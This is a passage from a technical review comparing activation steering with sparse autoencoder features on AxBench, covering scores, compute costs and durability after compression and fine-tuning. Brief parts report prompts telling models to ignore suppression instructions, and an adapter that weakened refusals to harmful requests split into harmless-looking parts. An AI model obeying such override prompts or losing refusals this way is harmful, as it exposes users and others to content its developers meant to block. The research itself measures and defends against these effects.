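Wu and colleagues may have used the wrong features from dictionaries that also contained good ones. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B by using only features with high output scores, which measure a feature's effect on the model's output. SAE steering scores nearly tripled. At the later layer, SAE features scored highest among the methods that change activations, and at the earlier layer they reached 90.7% of the best method's score.

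This result closes most of the gap between SAE features and ReFT-r1, but not the gap with prompting. Tripling the original SAE scores would give 0.57 at the earlier layer and 0.42 at the later one, while prompting scored about 1.07 at both. Filtering can also leave a developer with no feature for some concepts, which the average score doesn't reflect. Each AxBench concept comes from one feature, so discarding a feature that steers badly helps only if another feature can produce the same concept.

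In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published a rebuttal to AxBench that also replaced the features' names with Stack Exchange tags. They used two layers of Gemma-2-9B and tags from 11 forums on subjects from cooking to law. After discarding features with low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag. For each feature, they then tried clamping at 20 strengths and chose the best.

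On several forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where it scored roughly 0.6 on this model. They did not match prompting overall, but their concept ratings were nearly as high, so most of the gap must come from the other two ratings. The features could put baseball into an answer about as reliably as a prompt could, but did more harm to the rest of the answer. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research.

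The researchers tuned the method on seven forums and one layer, then found broadly similar effects on the other four forums and the second layer. They couldn't get it to work on Llama-3.1-8B.

### Why the rebuttal's features did better

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues report choosing the steering strength separately for each method and each concept. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe the same procedure in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, which reuses the benchmark. Jørgensen and Hansen, however, say that AxBench used one strength for every feature, which would have put many features at a disadvantage. AxBench uses a single constant factor only while tuning the methods' training settings, which may explain the confusion.

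Both studies chose strengths one feature at a time, so that doesn't explain their different results. The rebuttal's more thorough search probably helped somewhat. It used 15 instructions at a time to choose among 20 strengths, while AxBench used five instructions and 14 strengths. Clamping is an unlikely explanation, because Wu and colleagues also tried it, and it scored 0.088, about half the score for adding the decoder direction.

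To separate the effect of the features from the effect of their names, Jørgensen and Hansen compared their selected features with randomly chosen ones, using the original machine-written labels for both. The selected features steered better, even when the selection ignored output scores. So some of the gain came from choosing better features, not just from giving them better names. The number of active features per token, which an earlier study had linked to steering performance, made little difference.

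Concept names probably mattered as well. Prompting also scored higher with Stack Exchange tags than with the original labels, perhaps because "baseball" is easier for a model to use than a long description of biochemical vocabulary. This weakens the comparison with LoRA, whose score came from AxBench's original concepts. LoRA might also have improved if Jørgensen and Hansen had trained it on the simpler concepts.

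A more basic limit is that the rebuttal selects features first and names them afterwards. If no feature matches the tag "baseball" well, the tag drops out of the test and doesn't lower the score. Suppose a forum has 500 tags, 50 of them have a feature that scores 0.6, and the other 450 have none. The rebuttal would report 0.6, while a developer who asked for a random tag would get an average of 0.06. The experiment shows that some SAE features steer well and match their new labels. Testing whether a dictionary can supply a requested concept would require fixing the list of concepts first and counting every missing feature as a failure.

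*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* instead starts with a target level of Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scale that runs from remembering facts to creating something new, and uses gradients to work out how the sparse features should change to produce text at that level. For "understand", this method scored 0.950 with AxBench's ratings, compared with 0.752 for steering vectors built from contrasting examples. But a dense version of the same optimisation scored 0.907, so most of the improvement came from optimising the intervention rather than from using sparse features. For "evaluate", the sparse and dense versions scored almost the same, 1.399 and 1.389.

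### Mathematics and formatting

Tasks with checkable answers need no judge, even when the model writes freely before answering. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, compared one SAE feature with a difference in means on four sets of math word problems. The two Gemma 2 models had no instruction tuning and tended to answer without working through the problem. To create a contrast, Xie ran each problem with and without eight worked examples before it. The SAE feature was strongly active much more often when the examples were present.

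Constant steering with the feature made the smaller model repeat "Since" over and over, so Xie reduced the strength with each new token:

αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

Here t is the number of tokens generated so far, and ω and k set how fast the strength falls. With ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strength drops to an eighth of its starting value after two tokens.

The SAE feature did better in seven of the eight combinations of model and problem set. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of the sets, GSM8K (multi-step school problems) and SVAMP (shorter ones). It also shows the effect of adding a single word that imitates how the model tends to begin an answer under each kind of steering.

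| Model and test | No steering | Difference in means | "If" or "First" | SAE feature | "Since" or "to" | Eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 5.8 | 13.0 | 16.4 | 18.9 | 18.4 | 27.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SVAMP | 39.7 | 42.2 | 42.3 | 43.5 | 44.2 | 48.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 22.4 | 58.7 | 58.2 | 52.2 | 51.6 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, SVAMP | 64.7 | 56.0 | 57.4 | 70.8 | 68.3 | 80.6 |

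The first word in each pair is for the 2B model and the second is for the 9B model. Adding the word to the prompt did about as well as steering in almost every case. Both interventions therefore seem to work mainly by getting the model to start its answer in a way that leads it to work through the problem, and the comparison is largely between opening words. Eight worked examples did better than all the other methods.

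These percentages count an answer as correct if the right number appears anywhere in it, which favours answers containing many numbers. The SAE feature is still ahead in the same seven cases when only the last number counts. A more serious concern is that the SAE's scores on the 9B model use a different k for each problem set, apparently the best of those tried. If the difference in means was tuned less carefully, the comparison unfairly favours the SAE.

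Xie describes the methods as roughly equal on formatting instructions, but the individual results vary widely. With no instruction in the prompt, the difference in means made the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B produce valid JSON 97.6% of the time. The best SAE feature did so 43.9% of the time, and another feature whose label also mentioned JSON never did. The difference in means was slightly better at producing lowercase text (95.6% to 92.2%), while the SAE was better at uppercase (81.6% to 65.5%), using a feature labelled as relating to the rules in user agreements. The methods were about equal at making the model answer in another language.

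Xie's SAE method failed completely on requests to include a particular word, because nearly the same features were active with and without the instruction. The method needs one feature that stands out, while a difference in means can use many small changes spread over the whole activation.

Steering also beat direct instructions to write in lowercase, which the model followed 80.0% of the time, and in uppercase, which it followed 70.1% of the time. Prompting's advantage in AxBench therefore doesn't extend to every kind of control, and steering may work well for simple formatting rules that apply to every token.

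### Can trained steering catch up with prompting?

Wu, Yu and colleagues tried to close the gap with better training. Their method, RePS, uses pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept (yᶜ) and one without it (y). While the steering vector is active, training increases this quantity:

Δ⁺ = (β / |yᶜ|) log P(yᶜ | x) − (1 / |y|) log P(y | x)

Here x is the instruction, |y| is the length of an answer in tokens, and P is the probability that the steered model gives to an answer. The weight β is at least 1, and grows when the unsteered model considers the answer with the concept unlikely. A second quantity, Δ⁻, reverses the preference while the intervention removes any positive component along the vector. The same vector therefore learns both to add the concept and to suppress it:

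Loss = −log s(Δ⁺) − log s(Δ⁻)

The function s maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and increases with its input, so the loss falls when either quantity increases.

The table shows AxBench steering scores. The SAE row uses the original features, and this study did not test SAEs on the two larger models.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
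| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Steering vector trained with RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA trained with RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| Original SAE features | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | – | – |

The 2B and 9B models are from the Gemma 2 family and the others are from Gemma 3. In the smallest model, the best trained vector beats prompting. From 9B upwards, it stays at about 82% or 83% of the prompting score, so the gap isn't closing as models grow. A single vector also beats LoRA in the larger models, although LoRA trains many more parameters.

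Scores jump between 9B and 12B partly because the test conditions changed. The Gemma 3 models could write up to 768 tokens and the Gemma 2 models only 128, and Wu, Yu and colleagues found that longer answers nearly always score higher. They also tested the larger models on a smaller set of 100 concepts. These differences don't affect comparisons between methods in the same column.

Steering has a clearer advantage when a user is working against it. Wu, Yu and colleagues tried to make models avoid a behaviour while users' prompts told the models to ignore any instruction to avoid it. With an instruction at the start of the prompt, the suppression scores were 0.427 for the 12B model and 0.275 for the 27B model. With a trained vector, they were 0.870 and 0.734. The vector changes the model's activations, so a user's prompt can't turn it off. Without an attack, prompting still suppressed concepts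 better, scoring about 1.3 to steering's 1.0.

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) reports a method that beats prompting on AxBench in all six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models tested, which have between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. The method trains one adapter per model on answers for many concepts, then applies it unchanged to concepts outside the training set. It scored much higher than prompting in Llama-3.2-3B (1.62 versus 0.97), but only slightly higher in Qwen3-4B (1.59 versus 1.53).

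This is weaker evidence for steering than it first appears, because the adapter is the same for every concept and only the input specifies which concept to include. The training in effect made the model better at following a particular kind of prompt, which is different from computing a direction for a concept or amplifying an SAE feature. In five of the six models, the instruction rating fell even though the overall score rose.

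The scores aren't comparable with those in AxBench either. The published figures match a calculation that averages each rating over all the answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer. If half the answers get ratings of 2, 0 and 2 for concept, instruction and fluency, and the other half get 0, 2 and 2, AxBench gives every answer 0. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2, and an overall score of 1.2. This hides when a method can include the concept or follow the instruction but can't do both, which the harmonic mean was meant to catch.

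*MetaSteer* also suggests when a single vector might be enough. For each of 150 concepts, Jafari and colleagues compared the average change their adapter made with a steering vector for that concept. The two pointed in similar directions for changes of language or output format, but less so for concepts such as how to frame an argument. This fits Xie's results, where a difference in means was very good at producing JSON and lowercase text. However, a poor match rules out only the vector they tested, and another fixed vector might still work.

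### What the scores leave out

AxBench doesn't measure whether a steered answer is correct. A model steered toward baseball could mention it, explain in good English how to work out a tip and still get the sum wrong. The benchmark also doesn't check whether the same intervention changes the model's political views, honesty or willingness to refuse harmful requests. Steering can affect all three, so the method that ranks first in AxBench could also have the worst side effects.

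Jafari and colleagues did run some of these checks on their adapter. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on TruthfulQA changed little, with no consistent decline across models. But when they split harmful requests into a harmless instruction and a risky concept, the adapter weakened the models' refusals in some cases.

The ratings can be wrong even about what they measure. Jørgensen and Hansen steered Gemma with a feature for dinosaurs and asked it to name a video channel for students applying to graduate school. It produced names for a dinosaur channel, and the judge gave it the top score for following the instruction. In another test, steering with a feature tagged "training" produced a drawing of a house filled with the word "hypertrophy" (muscle growth). The judge gave the output a 0 for the concept, although the connection with physical training is obvious.

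How often judges make such mistakes depends on the question. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, a judge and one human annotator agreed on 94% of labels for whether a target concept was present. Jafari and colleagues compared their judge with one person on 50 outputs and found a correlation of about 0.70. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) set a harder task, deciding which of two answers put more emphasis on a value. People and the judge agreed on 70% of 240 comparisons. Corrected for chance, this gives a κ of 0.51:

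κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The human annotators agreed with each other at a κ of only 0.41, and judges from three model families agreed at 0.39. The model judges were therefore about as reliable as people, but a small difference on a question this subjective could easily depend on who does the rating.

Random mistakes don't necessarily change which method wins. If a judge wrongly gives a concept rating of 0 to one in five good answers, whatever method produced them, every method's average falls by a fifth and the order stays the same. A bias towards one method's style is more dangerous. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines scoring bias as a systematic change in score when only the surface of a text changes and its content stays the same:

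average score of T(x) ≠ average score of x

Here x is an answer and T is a change such as different formatting. Steering can cause such changes, so a judge could favour or penalise a method for reasons unrelated to its effect on the concept. Steering scores rose when Wu, Yu and colleagues trained models without the marker that ends an answer, and they suspected this was because the judge preferred longer answers.

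To test whether the judge was biased between methods, Jørgensen and Hansen asked a small group of Danish students to rate answers. The students were more generous than the judge on some ratings, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method. With so few raters, the trial could have missed a moderate bias. A bias would have to be implausibly large to explain why prompting scored more than five times as high as the original SAE features, but a slight preference for longer or tidier text could reverse a result like 1.399 against 1.389.

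## What does each approach cost to build and run?

Computing a steering vector takes a few seconds on one GPU, while training an SAE for the same model can take days. An estimate for a 9-billion-parameter model shows how many controls a developer would need before the SAE became cheaper. Using an existing control usually adds very little to the cost of running the model.

### One steering vector

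A language model performs roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per parameter for each token it reads. A model with 9 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.8 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. For a contrast set of 144 examples with 128 tokens each, the total is:

144 × 128 × 1.8 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations

This takes about three seconds at 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is about a third of the peak speed of an Nvidia A100 GPU. Averaging the activations and subtracting adds almost no time.

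Wu and colleagues spent less than $0.00006 to generate each AxBench example with a language model, so a set of 144 costs less than one cent.

Choosing the strength can take longer than computing the vector, because a model can read a whole passage at once but has to write one token at a time. AxBench tries 14 strengths on five instructions, with answers of up to 128 tokens, for a total of up to 8,960 generated tokens. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured about 57 milliseconds per generated token for Gemma-2-9B. At that speed, generating all 8,960 tokens one after another would take about eight and a half minutes, although a developer can save time by generating many answers at once. Another model then has to rate the answers.

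### One dictionary

Lieberum and colleagues trained each of their 16,384-feature SAEs on activations from 4 billion tokens. Gemma 2 9B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so the encoder and decoder together have 2 × 3,584 × 16,384 weights, or about 117 million. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to compute the output and four to compute the gradients. The costs are:

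Running the language model: 4 × 10⁹ × 1.8 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

Training the SAE: 4 × 10⁹ × 6 × 1.17 × 10⁸ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

The total is about 7.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, or nearly nine days on the same GPU. About 96% of those operations come from running the language model to produce activations. Storing the activations takes about 50 tebibytes, compared with about 14 kilobytes for a steering vector.

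Labelling the features adds little to the cost. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) puts the cost of describing one feature at about $0.0002 with GPT-4o-mini and $0.003 with the larger GPT-4o, so labelling all 16,384 features would cost about $3 or $50. The developer still has to choose a strength for each feature, as with a steering vector.

### How many controls justify a dictionary?

The strength search costs about the same either way, so it cancels out of the comparison. The dictionary breaks even when its training cost equals the cost of computing n separate vectors:

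n = 7.5 × 10¹⁹ / 3.3 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 225,000 concepts

This is nearly 14 times the number of features in the dictionary. Even if every feature represented a different concept the developer wanted, finding the vectors separately would take much less compute.

The table repeats the calculation for three of the dictionary sizes that Lieberum and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 9B, using their token budgets.

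| Features | Training tokens | Running the model | Training the SAE | Break-even | Break-even ÷ features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4 billion | 7.2 × 10¹⁹ | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 225,000 | 14 |
| 131,072 | 8 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 570,000 | 4.3 |
| 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 7.2 × 10²⁰ | 3.0 million | 2.9 |

Wider dictionaries take less compute per feature, but none of the three breaks even. For the widest dictionary, training the SAE takes more compute than running the language model.

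Different assumptions about the vectors change the break-even point but don't reverse the result. AxBench reuses the same negative examples (those without the concept) for every concept, so each new vector needs only 72 new examples, and the break-even for the smallest dictionary doubles to about 450,000. Vectors trained by gradient descent take more compute. Jin and colleagues cite about 6.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per concept for ReFT-r1, which gives a break-even of about 110,000. Even if ReFT-r1 needed four times as much compute on a 9-billion-parameter model, the break-even would be about 28,000, still more than the number of features.

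Wu and colleagues built dictionaries of steering vectors for about 16,000 concepts, using both difference in means and ReFT-r1. By the estimate above, 16,384 difference-in-means vectors take about 5.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 7% as many as the SAE takes. However, the list of concepts came from SAE feature labels, so somebody had to train an SAE first.

### What the break-even leaves out

The calculation mainly omits the value of concepts that nobody thought to ask for. A developer who doesn't know why a model is behaving strangely can't write a contrast set for the cause, but can look at which SAE features are active. If the SAE lacks a concept, however, adding it may require another dictionary, whereas a developer can add a steering vector for a new concept at any time.

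The calculation also assumes that one developer pays to train the whole dictionary. Anyone can download Lieberum and colleagues' SAEs, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists other public collections for Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Users of these models pay nothing for training, so the dictionary can be the cheaper option from the first concept onwards if it has a suitable feature. Developers of private models have no public dictionary to download, and those who modify a public model have to check whether its dictionary still works.

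One run of the model can also supply activations for several SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three places in each of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers, or 126 places in all. If one run supplies activations for a 16,384-feature SAE at every place, the computation per SAE falls to about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ operations and the break-even falls to about 10,000 concepts, which is fewer than the number of features. This helps only developers who need many SAEs, because one who wants controls at a single layer still has to do the whole run. The forward passes for a contrast set can likewise supply a vector at every layer.

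### What the large collections took

Gemma Scope has more than 400 SAEs in its main release, or more than 2,000 if versions with different sparsity are counted separately. To train them, Lieberum and colleagues used about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B took, excluding the compute for the larger model's predictions that Gemma learned from. They also put the total at over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, or about 6 × 10²² operations. By the estimate above, that is enough compute to make about 190 million steering vectors.

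The project stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. Storage also let them retrain SAEs with different settings, but reading the data fast enough was difficult because a single SAE for the 9B model needed more than a gibibyte per second.

McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data for Gemma Scope 2, roughly five times as much as for the original Gemma Scope, and trained over a trillion parameters. That total covers SAEs and other kinds of sparse model, some of which span several layers. To save time, they started the multi-layer models from single-layer ones they had already trained.

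Training SAEs doesn't always need resources like these. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* trained 30 SAEs on Gemma-2-9B in about 60 hours with two GPUs, or about four GPU-hours per SAE. Each run used about 500 million tokens, an eighth of the fewest used for any Gemma Scope SAE. Before any feature selection, these SAEs steered about as well as the Gemma Scope features at one of AxBench's two layers and somewhat worse than those at the other. The two studies chose their features differently, so this is only weak evidence that so little training is enough for steering.

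### Training on fewer activations

Running the language model takes most of the compute, so the most direct way to reduce it is to produce fewer activations and train on each one many times. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1 8B in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*. They fixed total SAE training at 1.28 billion activations, counting repeats, and varied how many were distinct. For a dictionary of about 16,000 features, using 20 million distinct activations 64 times each was almost as good as using 1.28 billion once. The SAE's explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that it reconstructs, was within 0.005 of the best result, 0.653.

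This lowers the break-even point for the 9-billion-parameter model. With 40 million activations, a more cautious choice, running the model takes 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations and training the SAE takes 9.0 × 10¹⁷. The break-even point falls to about 4,900 concepts, so the developer breaks even by using about 30% of the dictionary's features. Part of this reduction comes from shorter training. If the SAE is trained on the original 4 billion activations, counting repeats, the break-even point is about 10,700 concepts, or 65% of the features.

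Koriagin and colleagues checked interpretability, absorption and how well features detect concepts, and found no sharp drop at the smaller size. They didn't test steering. A small sample could also leave out rare concepts without much effect on average reconstruction. If a concept occurs with probability p at each token, independently of the others, the probability that it is missing from U tokens is:

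(1 − p)ᵁ

A concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens has about a 67% chance of never appearing in 40 million tokens of training data, and practically no chance of being absent from 4 billion. A dictionary of 16,384 features would probably have no feature for such a rare concept even with more data, but a much wider one might. Larger dictionaries needed more data in these experiments. At the largest training budget, each doubling of the dictionary roughly doubled the number of different activations required.

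### A short final fine-tune

Another method improves an SAE with little extra compute, whereas end-to-end training takes much more. Ordinary training rewards accurate reconstruction, even of details that hardly affect the model's predictions. End-to-end training also feeds each reconstruction through the rest of the model and penalises changes in the next-token probabilities. This requires extra passes through the full model and prevents SAEs from sharing stored activations. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) estimates that, for six SAEs at a middle layer, running the language model can take up to 48 times as much compute in end-to-end training as in ordinary training.

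Karvonen instead trains the SAE in the ordinary way and adds the second objective only for the last 25 million tokens:

Loss = ½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α KL)

α = ‖x − x̂‖² / KL

Here KL measures how much the reconstruction changes the next-token probabilities. The weight α makes the KL term equal to the reconstruction error. Training recalculates α for each batch and treats it as a constant. For example, if the reconstruction error is 2 and KL is 0.01, α is 200 and the loss is still 2. Because the loss stays the same size, the sparsity penalty doesn't need a new setting.

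The fine-tune closed 20% to 50% of the gap in prediction loss between the original model and the model running on reconstructions. It usually matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time, though it did worse for the sparsest SAE. For the 9-billion-parameter example, it would add about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 2.4% of the total, assuming four times the usual compute per token.

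Better predictions don't guarantee better control. On SAEBench, the fine-tune substantially improved ReLU SAEs on RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be changed without changing others, but it lowered their scores for removing spurious correlations. The fine-tune matters less for steering than for work that replaces activations with reconstructions, because clamping normally adds the reconstruction error back.

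### The cost of running a control

The table estimates the extra work per token for the same model, compared with its usual 1.8 × 10¹⁰ operations.

| Control | Extra operations per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a steering vector or decoder direction | about 4,000 | under 0.0001% |
| Clamping one JumpReLU feature | about 14,000 | under 0.0001% |
| Running a full SAE with 16,384 features | 2.3 × 10⁸ | 1.3% |
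| Running a full SAE with 131,072 features | 1.9 × 10⁹ | 10% |
| Contrast vectors computed for each input | at least 3.6 × 10¹⁰ | at least 200% |
| Adapter merged into the weights | 0 | 0% |

Measured generation time barely changes when one vector is added, whichever method it comes from. Jin and colleagues measured 57.2 milliseconds per token for Gemma-2-9B without steering, 57.0 with a difference-in-means vector and 57.5 with an SAE direction.

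Running the whole SAE is slower. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, measured 2.039 milliseconds per token for encoding and decoding with a 131,000-feature SAE on the same size of Gemma model, compared with 0.073 for adding a vector. A developer can often avoid this cost. If the intervention adds fixed amounts to several features, the decoder turns them into a single vector that the developer can compute in advance:

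v = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₖdₖ

Here each a is the amount added to a feature and each d is its decoder direction. Assogba and colleagues confirmed that the two versions give the same activations apart from tiny rounding errors. The shortcut doesn't work for clamping, where the amount added depends on the feature's current value.

The software that applies steering can add more delay than the arithmetic itself. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) reports that steering a robot-control model added about 31 milliseconds to a run of 127 milliseconds. Simple vector addition was almost as slow, because most of the delay came from the mechanism that interrupts the model to change its activations.

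Contrast vectors use so much compute because they need extra forward passes, which slow other methods too. *SteerVLM* (2025), which steers a model that handles images and text, attributes most of its added delay to one extra pass. LoRRA avoids extra passes at run time but requires training. If each of its 1,280 training examples has 128 tokens and takes the equivalent of six forward passes, training takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ operations. Compared with contrast vectors, the merged adapter would save that much compute after about 500,000 tokens of use.

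FLAS, a method from Jin and colleagues, reduces the setup needed for each new concept but slows generation. It trains one network on many concepts and then steers towards a new one from a written description, without a new contrast set or a dictionary. The network runs three times for every token, which raises the time per token on Gemma-2-9B by 39%, from 57.2 to 79.5 milliseconds. FLAS scored 1.113 on concepts absent from its training data, slightly above the 1.091 for prompting.

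## What must be redone when the model changes?

Developers compress, fine-tune and replace models, and any of these changes can stop an existing control from working. Steering vectors are less exposed than dictionaries to one kind of change. Suppose the change adds the same small vector s to every activation. Both averages in a difference in means then move by s, and the difference between them stays the same:

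(m₊ + s) − (m₋ + s) = m₊ − m₋

An SAE's encoder compares each activation with fixed thresholds, so the same shift can change which features fire. In the earlier example, feature 3 stayed off for x = (5, 1) because its dot product of 3.8 was below its threshold of 4. If x moves by (0.3, 0.3), about 8% of its length, the dot product rises to 4.22 and the feature switches on. Real model changes also stretch and rotate activations, which can disrupt both kinds of control.

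### Compressing the model

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) tested steering against toxic text in Gemma and Granite models. An eight-bit format shifted the models' average activations by 2% to 3% of their length, and a four-bit format shifted them by 7% to 11%, but steering still worked in both. With eight bits, the average steering push changed no more than it does when refit on the uncompressed model, so recomputing it would have gained little. The test covered only one behaviour, and *Steering Under Compression* (2026) points out that research on steering usually assumes full-precision weights.

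Pruning sets some of the weights to zero. The simplest version, magnitude pruning, removes the smallest weights. Another method, Wanda, also considers how large each weight's input usually is:

score = |weight| × length of its input over a sample of text

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, ran a public SAE for Gemma 3 1B on pruned versions of the model. The SAE's unexplained variance was 0.011 on the original model. When half the weights were removed, it rose to 0.024 with Wanda and 0.077 with magnitude pruning. They conclude that developers who prune with Wanda can keep their existing SAEs.

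Pruning had badly damaged these models, though. Perplexity (e raised to the power of the average next-token loss) rose from 64 to about 34,000 with Wanda and to above a million with magnitude pruning. A model in that state can't write usable text, so there is no useful behavior left to control. In a milder and more relevant test, removing 30% of Gemma 2 2B's weights with Wanda raised perplexity from 410 to 489 and unexplained variance from 0.267 to 0.283.

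Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, also tested interventions. They removed half the weights of Gemma-2-2B with Wanda, then compared the original SAE with one trained on the pruned model. In the residual stream, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance and the new one explained 88.3%. On RAVEL, which tests whether an intervention can change one fact without changing others, the new SAE scored higher on cities (an average of 0.63, against 0.58 for the original) but lower on Nobel laureates (0.71 against 0.81).

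The new SAEs may have been poor. The SAE for MLP outputs scored only 0.19 to 0.24 on cities, whereas doing nothing scores 0.5. SAEBench's version of RAVEL also trains a mask to choose the features. The results suggest that the old dictionary still contained useful features, but not that the features a developer had chosen before pruning would still work.

### Old steering vectors on fine-tuned models

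Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, swapped steering vectors between closely related models. They had trained the vectors by reinforcement learning, one for each layer, to improve answers to mathematics problems. They measured how much of the benefit carried over:

transfer = (accuracy with the other model's vectors − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with its own vectors − accuracy with none)

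| Vectors moved | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From base to instruction-tuned | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| From instruction-tuned to base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| From base to mathematics version | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| From mathematics version to instruction-tuned | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

The first row is closest to what a developer faces after fine-tuning a model, and there the old vectors kept more than half of their benefit. Where the score is −0.34, the transferred vectors made the model worse than using none, so reusing a vector without testing it isn't safe. Some of what transferred may be very simple. When Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it mainly made the model begin its answer with "To", and adding that word to the prompt gave about 75% of the gain. A difference-in-means vector for a concept such as politeness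 could transfer better or worse than these vectors.

Some developers write the steering into the weights before anyone fine-tunes the model. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, did this in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using a direction for brief answers. They then fine-tuned all the weights on ordinary data and measured the average answer length L:

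preservation = (L_base − L_tuned) / (L_base − L_steered)

In Llama-3.1-8B, steering cut the average answer from 169.8 tokens to 85.1, and fine-tuning on example answers cut it further, to 70.2. Preservation, the total reduction after fine-tuning divided by the reduction from steering alone, was therefore 1.18. In SOLAR-10.7B, steering cut the average answer from 126.5 tokens to 72.1, but fine-tuning brought it back to 128.2, for a preservation of −0.03. Average preservation over the five models was 0.73 after fine-tuning and 1.03 after reinforcement learning with a reward model.

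A second edit, which changed how often the models refused requests, lost 69% of its effect after the models trained on example answers. Only about 0.1% of those examples were refusals that worked against the edit. The edit lost 2% of its effect after reinforcement learning, but the two kinds of training used different data, so the comparison doesn't show which one preserves the edit better.

The behaviour came back even though fine-tuning undid, on average, only 0.4% of the edit's change along the steering direction. A developer therefore can't tell from the weights whether the control still works. Glass and colleagues suspect that the models learned another way to produce the old behaviour, in which case steering along the same direction again wouldn't help, but they didn't test this. They recommend steering at run time where possible and recomputing the vector after fine-tuning. A developer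 can also switch off a run-time vector during training so that the weights don't adapt to compensate for it.

### Old dictionaries on fine-tuned models

In 2024, early tests applied SAEs trained on base models to the matching chat models. In Mistral-7B's chat model, replacing activations with the base SAE's reconstructions raised the next-token loss by 0.10, compared with 0.08 for an SAE trained on the chat model. The same approach failed on Gemma v1 2B, where the base and chat versions had unusually different weights.

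The Mistral figures exclude the activations with extreme lengths, which were fewer than 1% of the total and which the base SAE reconstructed very badly. Training the base SAE on another 5 million tokens fixed this and made it nearly as good as the chat SAE, which had trained on 800 million tokens.

For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues started each chat model's SAE from the base model's SAE, then continued training it on the chat model's answers to real users' prompts. They report that this speeds up training and makes it easier to control the number of active features. It also allows a direct comparison of the features before and after the continued training.

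For the 9-billion-parameter model in the earlier estimate, updating a 131,072-feature SAE this way, with another 5 million tokens of training, takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, as much as computing 360 steering vectors. The initial training was equivalent to computing 570,000. If 5 million tokens are enough for the model in question, a developer who already has the SAE and uses more than a few hundred of its features could update it with less compute than recomputing the same number of steering vectors would take.

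Deep layers may need more retraining. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. At five layers from 1 to 23, SAEs from the base model worked almost as well in the instruction-tuned model as SAEs trained on it. At layer 27, the deepest, the base SAE did much more damage to the model's predictions. This failure matters for steering because Dream's features at layer 27 had the highest scores in the study's steering tests.

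An old dictionary can also help a developer identify what fine-tuning changed. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics and found that this mainly affected a small subset of SAE features. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) kept the SAEs fixed while fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B on four tasks, so any change in a feature's values had to come from the language model. A developer could use the same comparison to decide which labels to check first, although it would miss any new concept that has no feature in the old dictionary.

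### Moving a control to a different model

A new model often has activations with a different number of dimensions, so the old vector can't even be added to them. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained linear maps between a smaller model A and a larger model B from the same family, using both models' activations on the same text:

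h_B ≈ P h_A + b

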